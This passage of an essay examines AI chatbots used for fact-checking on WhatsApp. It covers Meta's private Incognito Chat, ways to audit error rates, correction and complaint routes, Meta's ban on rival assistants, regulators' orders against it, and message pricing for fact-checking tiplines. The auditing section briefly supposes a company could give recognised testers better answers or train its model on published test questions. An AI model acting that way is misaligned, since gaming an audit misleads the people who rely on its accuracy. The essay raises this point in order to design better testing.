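Keeping no record protects users, though. A record of their questions would show who had asked whether a rumour about abortion pills was true, or whether the police had arrested a neighbour. A hacker could steal it, or a court could demand it. Meta already uses conversations with Meta AI on its social networks to choose advertisements, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026), although WhatsApp conversations stay separate unless the user links the accounts. Incognito Chat avoids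 these dangers by keeping nothing, so nobody at Meta can look back to see how often it was wrong.

This is probably a good trade for people checking a rumour about their own health or relatives. It is worse for public facts such as polling hours, because the question reveals little about the person asking and a wrong answer can affect thousands of people.

### Finding errors without reading the chats

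Testers can question an assistant themselves and publish both the questions and the answers. The private design also helps them, because if Meta can't tell who sent a request, it can't easily recognise an auditor and give them better answers than ordinary users get.

A test has to be large to find rare errors. NPR put 30 questions to each chatbot. If an assistant is wrong about 2% of claims, the chance that 30 questions reveal no error is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. With 300 questions it falls to 0.2%. Even a large test of national election rules would miss a wrong answer about one district. Once a set of questions is public, a company can train its model to answer them, so testers need to publish each set only after using it and write a new one for the next round. A post on snurb.info, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns, calls for independent watchdog organisations to share this work, because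 academics alone can't repeat the audits often enough.

Users could also donate their chats with the assistant to researchers, which would show what people ask it. But donations can't give a reliable error rate. Suppose 1,000 people ask a question and 100 get a wrong answer. If 5% of those 100 donate their chats, perhaps out of annoyance, and 1% of the other 900 do, researchers receive 5 wrong answers and 9 right ones. The error rate would appear to be 36% instead of 10%. The bias could also go the other way, since people who never discover a mistake have no reason to report it. Eltigani and colleagues found that users of their WhatsApp chatbot let most bad answers pass. Donated chats may also quote forwarded messages from people who have not agreed to take part.

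Linking each verdict to a published fact-check would let readers see the evidence, and the fact-checker could correct the page if it was wrong. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes newsroom chatbots that answer only from their own outlet's reporting and vetted databases, and show the articles they used. Restricting the sources in this way also protects against planted pages. But such a chatbot is little help with a rumour that no reporter has covered. It could then ask the user's permission to send the question to a tipline, where a human could check the claim.

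A phone could deliver corrections privately. The assistant's operator would publish a list of verdicts it had withdrawn, and each phone would download the list and compare it with the answers saved in its own chats. The brother would see a notice that yesterday's answer about polling hours was wrong, and Meta would not learn that he had asked. No messenger seems to offer this. It couldn't work for disappearing chats unless the phone kept a short record of the verdicts.

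If the assistant wrongly calls the sister's message false, she may never find out, and if she does, she needs someone to complain to. Members of the International Fact-Checking Network must have a correction policy, but Meta's handling of other automated decisions is less encouraging. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that an AI system at Meta mistook three job listings for fraud and suspended the Facebook page of a small Brazilian newspaper with 45,000 followers. Brazilian journalists in this position say they get stuck with a support chatbot and can't reach a person.

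Courts may offer another route. Aspen Digital notes a ruling in Munich that Google is directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Someone an assistant falsely accused of a crime might rely on similar reasoning, but they would first need a copy of the answer. The sister, whose message was about polling hours, would have little basis for a lawsuit.

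### Meta's ban on outside assistants

The messenger's owner controls whether users can ask a second assistant there. Tiplines, shops and outside chatbots all connect to WhatsApp through its Business Platform. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that barred AI providers from offering their technology on the platform as "the primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality". The terms took full effect on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta AI stayed.

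Meta said the platform exists to help businesses support their customers and send them updates. It said general-purpose chatbots had put a heavy load on its systems and needed a kind of support it was not ready to give. PPC Land suspects that money mattered too, because WhatsApp's price list had no charge for chatbot conversations.

The load may have been real, but it can't be the whole explanation. Meta now carries outside chatbots in about thirty countries because authorities there intervened.

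Italy's competition authority began examining the new terms in November 2025 and forced Meta to suspend the ban there. On 16 February 2026, Meta began charging chatbot developers in Italy about $0.0691 per reply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. At that price, a free assistant sending a million replies a month would owe Meta about $69,100 a month. On 12 January, Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms after two AI companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained (Baumert, 2026, *Meta ordered by Brazil to suspend WhatsApp AI ban*).

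The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it might have to intervene before the investigation ended. On 4 March, Meta offered to readmit rival assistants for a fee. The Commission replied in April that the fee amounted in practice to the same ban, and it extended its case to Italy, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). In May, Meta offered rivals a month of free access.

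That did not satisfy the Commission, which on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, until the investigation ends (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It found that Meta appeared to be abusing a dominant position, and that rivals could suffer irreparable harm while the market was still forming. Meta had five working days to comply, and ignoring the order could cost it up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

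A Meta spokesperson called the order regulatory overreach that let some of the world's largest companies use a paid product for free, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The complaint has some force, since OpenAI and Microsoft can afford to pay. But small competitors would also have to pay the fee, while Meta AI doesn't. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Meta's law firm, Slaughter and May. The main investigation has no legal deadline.

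Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on 15 October, sets out the rules as follows.

| Where the user's number is from | Outside general-purpose assistants | Meta's charge to them |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Allowed | None since 13 May 2026 |
| Brazil | Allowed | Per reply since 11 March 2026 |
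| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October 2026 | None |
| Everywhere else | Barred | Not applicable |

Users in India, Nigeria and Indonesia, where people rely heavily on WhatsApp, therefore still have only Meta AI.

### What the rules mean for fact-checking bots

Fact-checking bots appear to be safe from the ban. Meta told TechCrunch that the ban was aimed at companies distributing general-purpose assistants, not at businesses that use AI to serve their customers. Meta also advertises that fact-checkers in nearly 50 countries answer users on WhatsApp. But a bot like Dubawa's, which uses a language model to answer any claim a user sends, comes close to offering AI as its main function, and Meta decides which bots the ban covers. The European order wouldn't necessarily help such a bot, because the order protects general-purpose assistants.

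The January terms also bar organisations from using the messages they receive, even in anonymous form, to train AI models, except to adjust a model for their own exclusive use. This seems to prevent tiplines from pooling their messages to train a shared claim-matching model, which would be most useful in languages where existing models are weak.

A platform can also cut off a fact-checker. In 2021 Twitter blocked access for Fátima, a bot from the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos that detected links to false information and alerted its followers, according to The Brazilian Report (2021). Aos Fatos said Twitter had already suspended the bot's account without warning for more than 10 hours.

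The more immediate problem on WhatsApp is cost. Replies to users had been free since November 2024, but on 1 October 2026 Meta began charging every organisation on the Business Platform for each reply, and stopped delivering replies from any that had not registered a way to pay. Its price guide lists no exemption for fact-checkers or charities. Under Meta's published terms, ChatGPT could answer a question about a rumour in Europe without paying Meta, while a tipline has to pay to send its fact-check.

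Meta's charges are small for an average tipline. Check's tiplines each served about 2,500 people in 2025. If each person received ten replies at 0.68 cents, the rate Meta gives for Brazil, the bill would be $170 a year. Busier tiplines would pay more. The Indian election tipline of 2019 received 157,995 messages, and four replies to each would cost about $4,300 at the same rate, just when its staff were busiest. Long conversations cost far more. ICTworks' *Meta wants to charge for WhatsApp messages* includes estimates from non-profit services, one of them $4,560 a month for a South African sexual and mental health service with 10,000 monthly users. Organisations can reply free for 72 hours to users who arrive through a Meta advertisement, so they can reduce the charge by buying advertising from Meta.

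Price is another reason to choose Meta's own AI. Meta estimates that 1,000 AI-written replies in Brazil cost about $27 with a simple outside model, $97 with a stronger one, and $40 to $50 with its own Business Agent, which it considers comparable to the stronger one. A fact-checking organisation that has lost income from Meta's programme could roughly halve its bill by switching from the stronger model to Business Agent. Meta's model would then write replies for an organisation that may need to check claims about Meta, and would receive users' messages to the fact-checkers.

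Non-profits on WhatsApp have discussed forming a coalition, asking Meta for exemptions and taking the matter to national regulators, according to ICTworks.
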